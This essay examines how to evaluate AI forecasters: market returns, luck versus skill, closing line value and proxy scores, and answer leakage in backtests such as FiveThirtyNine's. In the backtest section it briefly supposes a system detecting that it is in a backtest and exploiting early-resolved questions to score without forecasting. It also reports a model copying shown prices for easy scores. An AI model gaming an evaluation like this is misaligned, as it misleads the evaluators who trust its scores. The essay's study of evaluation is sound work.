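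Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, three quarters of them in sport. All the models saw the same news and market prices. These are the five that the paper highlights:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier rank | Average return, with 95% interval | Return rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 2 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 4 |
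| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | 0.909 ± 0.101 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | 0.883 ± 0.053 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 5 | 0.805 ± 0.040 | 5 |
| Market price | 0.187 | – | 0.899 ± 0.043 | – |

Grok 4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on return. This may be because the trading rule ignores how far a forecast is from the market price. It could also be luck, since the intervals for second, third and fourth place on return overlap heavily. None of the five models broke even. GPT-5 had a slightly better Brier score than the market but still lost about six cents per dollar.

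The stated rule buys Yes when a forecast equals the market price, even though such a forecast gives no reason to bet. The market price's own return of 0.899 would then be the return from buying Yes in every market, including many where Yes is unlikely. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that buyers of such longshots on Polymarket persistently lose money, whatever their experience. A model that beats 0.899 may therefore have done so only because it sometimes bought No.

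### How many bets a profit needs

Consider a bettor who stakes $1 at even money and wins 52.5% of the time. The expected profit is 5 cents per bet, a 5% edge. Each bet wins or loses $1, so the standard deviation of one result is about $1, and after N bets it is √N dollars. The expected profit reaches two standard deviations when

0.05 × N = 2√N, which gives N = 1,600.

By then the bettor expects to be $80 ahead. After only 100 bets, the bettor would be behind more than a quarter of the time.

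The price of the contracts matters as much as the number of bets. For a contract costing q dollars, the calculation becomes

N = 4(1 − q) / (q × edge²).

| Contract price | True chance with a 5% edge | Bets needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 94.5% | about 180 |
| 50 cents | 52.5% | 1,600 |
| 10 cents | 10.5% | 14,400 |

Most longshot bets lose and a few pay ten times the stake, so their results take far longer to average out. Prophet Arena's returns have wide intervals for the same reason.

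Luck also produces many winners. Of 1,000 traders with no edge, about 23 will finish more than two standard deviations ahead. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2026) examined 1.54 million Polymarket accounts and found that 69% had lost money, while the top 1% took 89% of all gains. If none of those accounts had any edge and all of them made many similar-sized bets, about 35,000 would still finish more than two standard deviations ahead.

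Some traders probably have skill. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) looked at profits from betting on when something would happen, rather than whether it would. Of 13,241 Polymarket accounts, 7.8% had profits significant at the 5% level. About 5% would pass with no skill, so most of those passes could be luck, and the paper estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts were skilled. It also tested whether success lasted. Of the accounts selected on the earlier half of the data, 22.5% were significant again on the later half, compared with 9.0% of other accounts.

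All these figures become unreliable when one event decides many bets. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that 50.6% of traders in strongly Republican US postcode areas made a profit, against 33.7% in strongly Democratic ones. The gap arose because more traders in the Republican areas had bought Trump contracts before the 2024 election, which Trump won, and not because they were better forecasters. In simulations by Jia and Sun, 12.5% to 39.4% of the apparent discoveries of skill were false when linked bets were treated as independent. A method that grouped the linked bets reduced this to below 1%.

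### The AI traders of 2026

Alexander met the founder whose AI reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. Alexander believed both founders, but noted that the stock-market result could be luck.

Luck is a poor explanation for the Kalshi story, if the story is complete. A trader with no edge who starts with $35 will end with at most $35 on average, whatever the betting strategy. The chance of reaching $2 million therefore can't exceed 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. If luck produced this success, we would expect tens of thousands of other accounts to have gone broke, far more than a few AI startups are likely to have run.

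But the calculation assumes the founder deposited only $35. If the founder later deposited another $100,000, the chance rises to about 1 in 20. An evaluator would need the account's full list of deposits, withdrawals and bets, with the price, size and time of each. A win rate is no substitute, because someone with no edge who buys only 90-cent contracts will still win about 90% of the time.

The stock-market claim is harder to assess because Alexander doesn't say how long the record is or how much the portfolio fluctuates. If its annual results have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a portfolio with no edge would finish a year at least 25 points ahead about one time in 20. There are also many AI trading firms, and they don't tell journalists about their bad years.

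For this reason, the losing accounts matter as much as the winning one. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January to March 2026. They reported the results of every account, which founders' stories don't do. All six models lost money, between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the same models traded for the last four weeks, the average loss was 1.1%. A newer model made 6.0% there in three days of simulated trading. A company that published only the last figure would seem to have a successful trader.

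The record should also be net of fees. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed past Kalshi trading and found that transaction costs could cause heavy losses for agents that traded carelessly. Costs of 2% would reduce a 5% edge to 3% and raise the number of even-money bets needed to detect it from 1,600 to about 4,400.

A profit that is clearly not luck may still come from something other than better forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an agent's forecasts fixed and changed only which bets it took, how much it staked and how it controlled risk. The agent's results improved, although the sample was small. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) tests whether traders chose sides well by keeping their markets, stakes and timing and randomising which side they took. The test does not show why they chose well. In basketball markets they may have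 read injury news faster than others, and in geopolitical markets they may have had secret information. An AI that checks hundreds of markets an hour could profit from speed alone, in which case its forecasts would not help someone planning for next year.

The Kalshi founder's account suggests something like this. The founder told Alexander that the system couldn't multiply its money as much again, because it had already taken the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

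The most useful step a company could take is to state its strategy, and the accounts that will use it, before it starts trading. On Polymarket, anyone can later check those accounts' trades because they are settled on a public blockchain. A trader with no edge has a 2.3% chance of finishing at least two standard deviations ahead in one account named in advance. If the company runs 100 independent accounts with no edge and names the best one afterwards, the chance that this account is that far ahead is about 90%.

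## Closing line value: scoring against the last price before the outcome

A bettor with a 5% edge at even money needs about 1,600 bets before the profits stand out from luck. Many sports bettors judge their skill sooner by checking whether the odds they took were better than the last odds on offer before the game. Those last odds are the closing line, and the improvement on them is the closing line value. The same comparison, made with a later market price, could score an AI forecaster on a slow question years before it resolves, as long as that price is a good enough estimate of the probability.

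### How bettors calculate it

Decimal odds give the total payout on a $1 bet, so odds of 2.00 are equivalent to a contract costing 50 cents. The formula is

closing line value = odds taken / closing odds − 1.

Someone who takes odds of 2.10 on a team that closes at 2.00 has a closing line value of 5%. If the team's true chance is 50%, as the closing odds imply, the bet also has an expected profit of 5% (0.5 × 2.10 − 1). Both figures are the same whether the team wins or loses.

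Closing odds usually include the bookmaker's margin. In an even game, a bookmaker might offer 1.91 on both teams, so a bettor loses 4.5% on average. *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl* removes this margin before comparing odds, which turns the 1.91 back into 2.00. A bettor who took 1.95 then has a closing line value of −2.5%, rather than the +2.1% given by the unadjusted odds. *Do You Have Closing Line Value?*, from Matter of Stats, likewise counts a bet as a success only if its expected return is positive under the bookmaker's final estimate of the probabilities.

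Removing the margin from an uneven game requires guessing how the bookmaker divided it. Suppose the closing odds are 1.20 on the favourite and 4.80 on the underdog. Splitting the margin in proportion gives the underdog a 20% chance and fair odds of 5.00, so a bettor who took 5.10 beat the fair closing odds by 2%. If the bookmaker put more of the margin on the underdog, so that its true chance is 19%, the fair odds are 5.26 and the same bettor's odds were 3% too low. Buchdahl calls an equal split "crude and frankly inaccurate" and recommends methods that allow for people overbetting underdogs.

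### Fifty bets instead of several thousand

Buchdahl's main argument for closing line value is that it reveals an edge in far fewer bets than profit does. The profit on an even-money bet has a standard deviation of about 1.00 per dollar, while Buchdahl puts that of closing line value at about 0.1. Because the number of bets needed scales with the square of the standard deviation, a 5% edge reaches two standard deviations after 16 bets instead of 1,600. Buchdahl estimates that closing line value needs perhaps as few as 50 bets and profit several thousand. These estimates imply a stricter standard, since a 5% average is about 3.5 standard deviations above zero after 50 bets when measured by closing line value, and after about 4,900 when measured by profit.

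Buchdahl compared other bookmakers' football odds with those at Pinnacle, a bookmaker that accepts expert bettors instead of banning them, and took a sample of 952 bets that seemed good value. By the start of the match, the odds on 756 of them had shortened or stayed the same, and the average shortening was 3.94%. Buchdahl calculates that 65 bets would have been enough to rule out chance.

Ruling out chance doesn't show that anyone forecast football well. Buchdahl's explanation is that the other bookmakers had been too generous and had to correct their odds. A bettor could have found all 952 bets by comparing two websites, without knowing anything about the teams.

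The argument also depends on Pinnacle's prices being accurate on average, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Over nearly 20,000 bets that Buchdahl's system chose using Pinnacle's odds, the expected profit was 4.0% and the actual profit was 3.4%. *A view from the Pinnacle* repeated the test with Buchdahl's data on 22 European football leagues and found an expected profit of 3.8% and an actual profit of 3.6% over 31,247 bets. Luck would typically move the average return on that many even-money bets by about 0.6 percentage points, and by more at longer odds, so the agreement is close. However, the two tests probably share many matches, and both used Pinnacle's odds from before the close. Buchdahl's article also appears on the site of a company that sells alerts based on this method.

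### Why a later price can replace the outcome

Suppose an AI system gives an event a 60% chance when the market price is 50%, and a month later the price is 58%. Call these three numbers a, b and c, and let y be the eventual outcome (1 or 0). On the Brier score, the system's edge over the price it was shown is

edge = (b − y)² − (a − y)² = (a − b)(2y − a − b).

The y² terms have cancelled, which makes the edge linear in the outcome. Its expected value therefore depends only on the expected value of y. If the event really has probability c, the evaluator can put c in place of y and get the same expected edge:

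(0.60 − 0.50) × (2 × 0.58 − 0.60 − 0.50) = 0.006.

Scoring against the outcome gives +0.09 if the event happens and −0.11 if it doesn't. The average is 0.58 × 0.09 − 0.42 × 0.11 = 0.006, as before, but the standard deviation is almost 0.10, about 16 times the average. Scoring against c removes this noise, which has variance 4(a − b)²c(1 − c).

Some luck remains, because news during the month could have moved the price either way. Suppose that over many such questions the later price averages 58%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The edge against the later price then has a standard deviation of 0.02, and its average would be two standard errors above zero after about 44 independent questions. Scoring against outcomes would take about 1,080 questions to reach the same threshold.

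The log score works in the same way if the evaluator weights its two possible values by c and 1 − c.

Scoring against the later price c is valid only if c is unbiased, which is a stronger condition than calibration. Events with a later price of 58% must happen 58% of the time, even among the questions where the system forecast 60%. A price that never moved from the base rate would be calibrated, but scoring against it would penalize every forecaster who knew more than the base rate.

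### Proxy scoring rules

Statisticians call a stand-in for the outcome a proxy. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) proved in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that scoring by squared distance from a proxy is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. Every individual proxy value can still be wrong. *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends the idea beyond yes-or-no events and shows that an unbiased proxy preserves the ranking of forecasts. If the proxy also varies less than the outcome does, it makes comparisons between forecasts more precise.

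Witkowski and colleagues wanted scores immediately, so they used the crowd's own forecasts as the proxy instead of waiting for a later price. They took the average forecast on each question and pushed it away from 50%, because people who each hold part of the evidence tend to be too cautious as a group. Their formula, for an average forecast m, was

proxy = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²),

which turns an average of 70% into 84%.

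The test used 98 questions from the Good Judgment Project, which supplied geopolitical forecasts to US intelligence agencies. The researchers took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. They scored each pair on up to 30 questions, once with the proxy and once with the real outcomes, and picked a winner each time. They then checked both picks against the outcomes of 30 other questions.

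The proxy was slightly better than the outcomes at identifying the better forecaster when there were one to four questions, but worse when there were five or more. At 30 questions, the proxy identified the better forecaster an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for the outcomes. We would expect this from a measure with little noise and some bias, because low noise helps most when there are few questions, and adding questions doesn't reduce bias.

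The proxy did better at predicting which forecaster would win on a particular set of 30 open questions. Proxy scores on those questions were right 71% of the time, as often as the outcomes of 30 other questions. An organisation deciding whose forecasts to trust on its current questions could therefore learn about as much from the proxy today as from a record that took months to collect.

A related method handles stand-ins that are themselves yes-or-no answers, such as an early ruling that is sometimes wrong. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) corrects the score for known error rates. If an early ruling is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the corrected score is

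(0.9 × score if the ruling is right − 0.1 × score if it is wrong) / 0.8.

A 60% forecast then scores 0.135 after an early "yes" and 0.385 after an early "no", instead of the usual 0.16 and 0.36. If the true answer is yes, the average is 0.9 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 0.385 = 0.16, the same score the true outcome would have given. The corrected scores are further apart, so the correction adds noise. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes how to build both kinds of stand-in from forecasters' own predictions.

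### Whelan's test on 3,670 basketball games

Many bettors believe that a positive closing line value guarantees a long-run profit. The economist Whelan tested this in *The Truth about Closing Line Value* (2026), using 3,670 NBA games from three seasons. The data included nearly 35,000 quotes from US bookmakers at each of six times, from a day before the game to ten minutes before. Whelan compared each quote with the median closing odds, sorted the quotes into ten equal groups by closing line value, and calculated a bettor's profit or loss in each group.

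Bets with positive closing line value did better than bets with negative value, but three of the five groups with positive value lost money on average. The ninth group beat the closing odds by 5% but made only 0.2%, and the top group made 11.4%.

Whelan left the bookmaker's margin in the closing odds, which explains most of the losses. With a margin of 4.5%, a bettor at the closing odds gets back 95.5 cents per dollar on average. Someone who beats those odds by 5% should get back 1.05 × 95.5 = 100.3 cents, a profit of 0.3%. The ninth group actually made 0.2%, which is very close. The result refutes the promise of profit, but it also suggests that the closing odds, once corrected for the margin, predicted returns well.

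Whelan accepts that a bettor may be skilled if the market consistently moves in their favour. He criticises the professional bettor known as Spanky for overselling closing line value, but Spanky had also said in 2021 that bettors must beat the closing line by "enough to overcome the bookmaker's vig", or margin. An AI system that only submits forecasts pays no margin, so it can show skill without being skilled enough to profit from betting.

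Bettors could not have planned on the 11.4% return, because Whelan sorted the bets by how the odds later moved. At odds quoted a full day before the game, the top group made 16% and the bottom group lost 25%, but a bettor choosing that early had no sure way of knowing which group a bet would end up in. Some of the top group's value may also have come from one bookmaker offering unusually generous odds, and finding those takes careful shopping rather than forecasting.

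Whelan chose NBA games partly because their odds don't overprice underdogs. In college basketball, where the odds do overprice them, the easiest way to get closing line value is to back heavy underdogs early. The closing odds on those teams are so poor that bets placed at much better odds still lose money.

### Closing prices that overshoot

Closing odds are generally more accurate than earlier ones. Alpha Architect's *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* (2013) summarises Miller and Rapach's study of American football odds at three points in the week. One person set the first odds, eight to ten bettors shaped the second and the wider public shaped the last. The odds became more informative at each stage, but Miller and Rapach also found pricing errors related to public sentiment.

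A price can become more accurate overall and still move too far in predictable cases. Moskowitz, in *Asset Pricing and Sports Betting*, analysed more than 100,000 betting contracts from four US sports. Momentum pushed prices further in the same direction between open and close, and the game results then completely reversed the effect. A bettor who bought early on momentum would have had positive closing line value with no better knowledge of who would win. Wheatcroft (2020), in *Profiting from overreaction in soccer betting odds*, found that football odds overreact to winning and losing runs.

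The bias can depend on which market the evaluator picks for the same match. Hegarty and Whelan found that ordinary football odds were strongly biased against people who bet on underdogs, but that forecasts were efficient in the Asian handicap market, where bookmakers give the weaker team a head start in goals.

Prediction markets have their own biases. In Le's data, for example, political contracts priced at 70 cents really had about an 83% chance. Suppose a system says 83% when the price is 70%, and the price then does not change. Scored against the later price, the system does 0.017 worse per question than someone who copied the shown price, though it would do 0.017 better if scored against outcomes. An evaluator can correct for this by converting each price to how often similar events happened in the past, but past frequencies on short questions may not apply to long ones.

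### Scoring an AI forecast a month later

In sports betting, the obvious time to record the closing price is the start of the game, when betting stops. On a prediction market, trading often continues while the event unfolds. The last price before a bill's deadline may be 99 cents because the bill passed that morning. Scoring a forecast against that price is nearly the same as scoring it against the outcome, and just as noisy. For slow questions, evaluators do better to use the price at an interval fixed in advance, such as a month after the forecast.

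Some questions will resolve within that month, and the evaluator must keep them in the sample, using the outcome as the price. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening this year and a 10% chance of happening this month. If the month passes without it, the fair price falls to about 11%. An evaluator who dropped the questions that had already resolved "yes" would see prices like this one fall every time, and a system that always guessed too low would seem to have predicted the drop.

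Karger and colleagues built a version of this method into ForecastBench at its launch. Until a market question resolved, they scored each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, updating the score nightly. Once the question resolved, they used the real outcome instead. They reasoned that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. This justification is weaker for questions still years from resolving, but comparing forecasters requires only an unbiased price, not one near 0% or 100%.

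The first of the method's two weaknesses was that forecasts on open questions got better scores than forecasts on resolved ones. A forecaster who correctly says 50% scores 0 while the price is 50%, but 0.25 once the question resolves, whatever the answer (lower is better). The difference cancels out when two systems answer the same questions, but it favours a new system with mostly open questions over an old one with mostly resolved ones.

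The method's other weakness was that it rewarded copying. On the first night after the forecasts were due, the price had barely moved, so a system that had submitted the price at the time got an almost perfect score. Karger and colleagues filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd forecast from the due date, and acknowledged that some might find this too generous. Bastani and colleagues later found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 copied almost exactly the prices it was shown, so it would have scored very well in those first days. Taking the difference between the system's score and the shown price's score removes this reward, because an exact copy then has an edge of zero.

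By August 2026, the market scores that Dominus analysed covered only resolved questions. Dominus's figures also give a rough idea of how long an evaluator should wait. Over ten days, the market price's Brier score improved from 0.0843 to 0.0767. If prices are unbiased, the 0.0076 improvement equals the average squared price change, so prices typically moved by about nine percentage points. But the price's squared error fell by only 9%, so a system with an insight about next year would often get no credit for it within ten days.

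### What recent AI evaluations measure instead

No AI evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to report closing line value, or an edge measured against a later price. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) collects closing prices from the forecasting site Manifold, but uses them as a competing forecast and as an upper limit on what a human crowd could achieve. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compare agents with the market price at the deadline for submitting forecasts. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays past prediction markets, scores forecasts only against outcomes, and Yang and colleagues do the same when they calculate betting returns. A June 2026 review of market-based measures by Vaticinus Research includes none that use a later price.

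The nearest example is the trading contest run by Zhang and colleagues, which valued each model's open positions at the current bid, the price at which the model could sell immediately. If a model bought a contract at 50 cents and the bid rose to 58, its account showed an 8-cent gain before anyone knew the outcome. This gain is closing line value in dollars, but the published account values combined it with profits and losses on settled contracts, and larger bets counted for more.

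ForecastBench could report the measure without collecting new forecasts, because it already records crowd forecasts every night. For example, scoring the superforecasters' forecasts on the 33 open market questions against current prices would give a provisional result on all 90.

### When the price never catches up

The most serious limitation for an AI with real insight is that the market may not discover what the AI knew. Suppose the system correctly says 60% when the price is 50%. Its true edge is 0.010 per question, but the edge an evaluator measures depends on how far the price has moved:

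| Average later price | Edge against the later price | Edge against outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| 57.5% | +0.005 | +0.010 |
| 55% | 0 | +0.010 |
| 52.5% | −0.005 | +0.010 |
| 50% | −0.010 | +0.010 |

The price has to move more than halfway to the forecast before the system gets any credit. If the price doesn't move at all, a system that is better than the market scores as worse by the same amount. Buchdahl concedes a similar exception in betting, where people with genuinely new forecasting models may show no closing line value at first because nobody else has their information. Buchdahl expects bookmakers to notice once these people bet more money, but an AI that only submits forecasts to a benchmark places no bets for traders to notice.

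A more lenient measure is (a − b)(c − b), which is positive whenever the price moves towards the forecast, even slightly. In the fourth row it would average +0.0025. It is closer to what bettors use, since a bettor whose odds don't move has a closing line value of zero, not a negative one. But it isn't a proper score, because a system that expects the price to rise could increase its expected score by saying 95% instead of 60%. It is therefore better for checking whether a system's disagreements with the market are in the right direction than for ranking systems.

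Prices are more likely to be slow in thin markets, where few people trade. On Manifold, a question's creator sets the opening probability, which is 50% by default, and it stays there until someone bets. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* had to use this number when a market had no bets before a model's training cutoff. Treating it as an estimate of the truth would reward a system for forecasting 50%. The results of *AIA Forecaster* also suggest that prices vary in quality. Its system had a better Brier score than the price on an early set of ForecastBench questions, but a worse one on heavily traded markets.

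### When the price moves for the wrong reason

A system can also get credit it doesn't deserve. If it reads a news story at noon and raises its forecast to 60%, and traders read the same story at one o'clock, the price will move towards the forecast and the system will seem to have an edge, when it was only an hour faster. On ForecastBench, where the shown price is ten days old, a system could seem to have an edge just by reading the news from those ten days. An evaluator can test for this by starting the comparison from the price a day after the forecast. If the edge disappears, it came from speed.

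A system that trades can itself move the price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language-model traders, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker who quoted prices. Each order moved the price, especially in thin markets. As the models' share of trading grew, the price followed the asset's true value more closely, but the ranking of the three model families depended on how aggressively each one traded when it saw a gap between price and value. An evaluator who had only the prices could have mistaken aggressive trading for better judgement.

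The price may follow an AI's forecasts even if the AI never trades. Suppose a well-known system wrongly says 60% about an event with a true chance of 50%, and traders believe it and push the price from 50% to 60%. The system has an edge of +0.010 when scored against the later price, but −0.010 when scored against outcomes. Keeping the forecasts secret until the evaluator has recorded the later price prevents traders from copying them. Secrecy doesn't help if the traders are asking the same language model for advice, because the price can then move towards the system's mistakes even if nobody has seen its forecasts.

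## FiveThirtyNine and other backtests: how answers leak in

Scoring forecasts against a later market price can cut the wait from years to about a month, and a backtest removes it. The evaluator takes questions that have already resolved, limits the system to what it could have known at some earlier date, and scores its forecasts at once. Metaculus would need more than five years to collect enough shared questions to confirm a lead as small as the Pros' in spring 2026, but a bot could answer that many resolved questions in an afternoon. The scores measure forecasting skill only if the system doesn't already have the answers, which is very hard to ensure.

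### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) called the bot superhuman because it did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and they considered such crowds mostly superhuman. The bot was a set of instructions for OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against the event, weigh them, and then check and adjust its probability.

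The evidence was a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's stated training cutoff of October 2023 and limited the bot's searches to articles published before a certain date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, a difference of about one question.

On the Brier score the bot got 0.0934 and the crowd 0.0952, according to a Metaculus review, *AI forecasting in 2026*. But the bot's original forecasts had scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. It moved ahead only after its developers applied Platt scaling, which recalibrates every forecast with one formula:

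new odds = c × (old odds)ᵃ.

With c = 1 and a = 1.5, for example, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (odds of 8 to 1). The crowd's forecasts were not adjusted this way. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted too. The question is fair, although FutureSearch builds forecasting systems itself and declared a conflict of interest.

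The final lead of 0.0018 would be weak evidence even if no answers had leaked. Suppose the bot's and the crowd's forecasts typically differed by ten percentage points, on events about as uncertain as the crowd's score suggests. By the variance formula for paired differences, the gap between their scores over 177 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 0.0046 from chance alone. Two equally good forecasters would finish at least 0.0018 apart about 70% of the time, and a true lead of that size would need about 4,700 questions to reach two standard deviations.

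The result also did not replicate on other questions. Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier AI forecaster, ran FiveThirtyNine's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. Readers reported in the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming* that the bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. Luck is a poor explanation for this gap of 0.054. Assuming independent questions, the gap's standard deviation would have been at most 0.017, even if the bot's and the crowd's forecasts had typically differed by 30 percentage points.

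The failed replication doesn't prove that leaks caused the original result. The new questions were probably harder, since the crowd also scored worse on them. One reader also wouldn't trust Halawi's work until someone else had checked it. But Halawi also found that GPT-4o had information about Mike Johnson becoming Speaker of the US House of Representatives. That happened at the end of October 2023, around the supposed cutoff, and one of the Metaculus questions was about it.

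An earlier system, described by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, did worse than the crowd in its own backtest, with an average Brier score of 0.179 against the crowd's 0.149. They wrote in the abstract that the system "nears the crowd aggregate", but FutureSearch pointed out that they treat a difference of 0.02 as large elsewhere in the paper.

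### Questions that give away their answers

In a backtest, a system can sometimes work out the answer from the fact that the question has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question has resolved by 2025, the answer must be "no". Similarly, a question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 can resolve by January 2024 only if the answer is "yes".

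Halawi, Zhang and colleagues selected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including those with later deadlines. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early and so could be answered without forecasting. In a 2025 dataset called PROPHET, the share was at least 10%.

Even 3.8% can matter when the gaps between scores are small. If a system that averages 0.179 answered 3.8% of its questions perfectly for this reason, its score would improve by about 0.007, almost four times FiveThirtyNine's lead. The crowd couldn't benefit in this way because it made its forecasts before the questions resolved. Paleka and colleagues don't show that any system did, and a system would first have to detect that it was in a backtest.

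Evaluators can fix this by using only questions that were certain to be settled by the test date, whatever the answer. In December 2026, they could include a question with a June 2026 deadline, but would have to drop one with a 2030 deadline even if the event had already happened. This removes the leak, but it leaves fewer questions and excludes long-range ones.

#### Questions written from later news

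Some evaluators make up for the shortage of old questions by having a language model write new ones from news articles about what happened next. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so the questions do too. One question in the Daily Oracle dataset is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a system that notices that the questions mostly describe real events can answer "yes" without knowing anything about Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate, by what they call a subjective judgement, that over 90% of the dataset consists of such overly specific questions.

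They also measured how accurately a model could answer using only patterns in the questions. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the dataset's earlier questions and tested it on the later ones without any news articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. On ordinary yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and Manifold, where guessing gives 50%, the same kind of test gave accuracies of only 55% and 59% respectively.

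Writing a second version of each question with the opposite answer helps, but it doesn't make the subjects any more natural. It also doesn't add the missing questions about things that stopped happening. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about a company's revenue in late 2025. If the company closed early in 2025, few later articles would mention it, and a question writer working from those articles would probably never ask about its revenue.

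### Search engines that return the future

A forecasting system usually needs to search for news, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date. Most search engines can filter by date, but they use the date attached to a page, and the contents may have changed since. One of FiveThirtyNine's test questions asked whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A reader in the LessWrong discussion searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with a date limit of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but included updates from 19 April 2024. The reader later found that the bot's code also checked for tags showing when a page was last updated, but such tags may be no more reliable.

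*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) describes an even clearer case. The system was forecasting, as if on 30 January 2026, which country would win silver in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. A Brave search returned a page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists from the 8 February race.

Even an unchanged old page can leak information, because today's search engine ranks it. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, and the top results were about US politics. Few people would have linked that date with politics before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute. A search for "June 18", a more ordinary date, gave mostly neutral results. These examples suggest leakage but don't prove it, since nobody can rerun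 the searches on Google as it was in 2018.

Removing the pages that obviously mention later events doesn't fully solve the problem. Some of those pages may have contained mistaken predictions before someone updated them, so deleting them can also remove misleading sources that a real forecaster would have had to deal with.

#### How often filtered searches reveal the answer

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, November 2026) provides the best measurement of this problem. It recorded what search services returned for prediction-market questions while the questions were still open. After the questions resolved, it reran the same searches for 60 of them with each service's date filter on. A language model that knew the outcomes then checked the results for later information, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash used those results to make forecasts.

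| Search results | Results with later information | Questions where they all but gave the answer | Gemini's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, recorded before resolution | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |

Gemini appeared to forecast very well with Exa's filtered results, but it did only slightly better than always answering 50% with results recorded at the time. Over the full set of questions, Gemini scored almost the same with Exa's and Tavily's recorded results (0.213 and 0.218), so Exa's search isn't simply better than Tavily's. Serper's improvement was too small to be statistically significant.

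The first row is above zero partly because the checking model raised false alarms and partly because some answers were already public, so the other figures in the middle columns are probably a little too high. But the Brier scores, which don't depend on the checking model, show the same problem.

### What the model already knows

A model with no search tool may still have been trained on data that contains the answer. Developers publish a training cutoff so that users know when a model's knowledge may be out of date, but Paleka and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee that the model has no later information. Some developers base the cutoff only on the main training text, then train the model on more recent user feedback.

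The August 2024 version of GPT-4o normally denied knowing about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in San Francisco on 15 November. They can't be certain this was a leak, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting and the model could have guessed the date. Developers can also reveal later events in the instructions they add to every conversation. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

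The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, since a model can't have trained on events after its release unless the developer updates it later. A buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff would also prevent most leaks. Either choice shortens the period an evaluator can use. Developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, so the newest models have the fewest usable questions.

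Training data can also contain other people's forecasts. Since May 2023, Manifold users have been betting on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. Even if a model's training data doesn't include the outcome, it may include this page, and the model may repeat the crowd's forecast. Matching the crowd's score would then be little evidence of the model's own judgement. Showing the model the market price and measuring how much it improves on that price avoids the problem.

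#### Telling a model to forget

The easiest fix would be to tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so any of the models might know the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the models could follow this instruction, they should have done about equally well on both sets.

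The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember widely reported events more firmly.

The older questions don't seem to have been much easier. Metaculus users' early forecasts scored 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the newer ones. But forecasting events in 2025 with only the knowledge of 2022 is harder than forecasting events in 2023, so some of the remaining gap may come from the longer time span.

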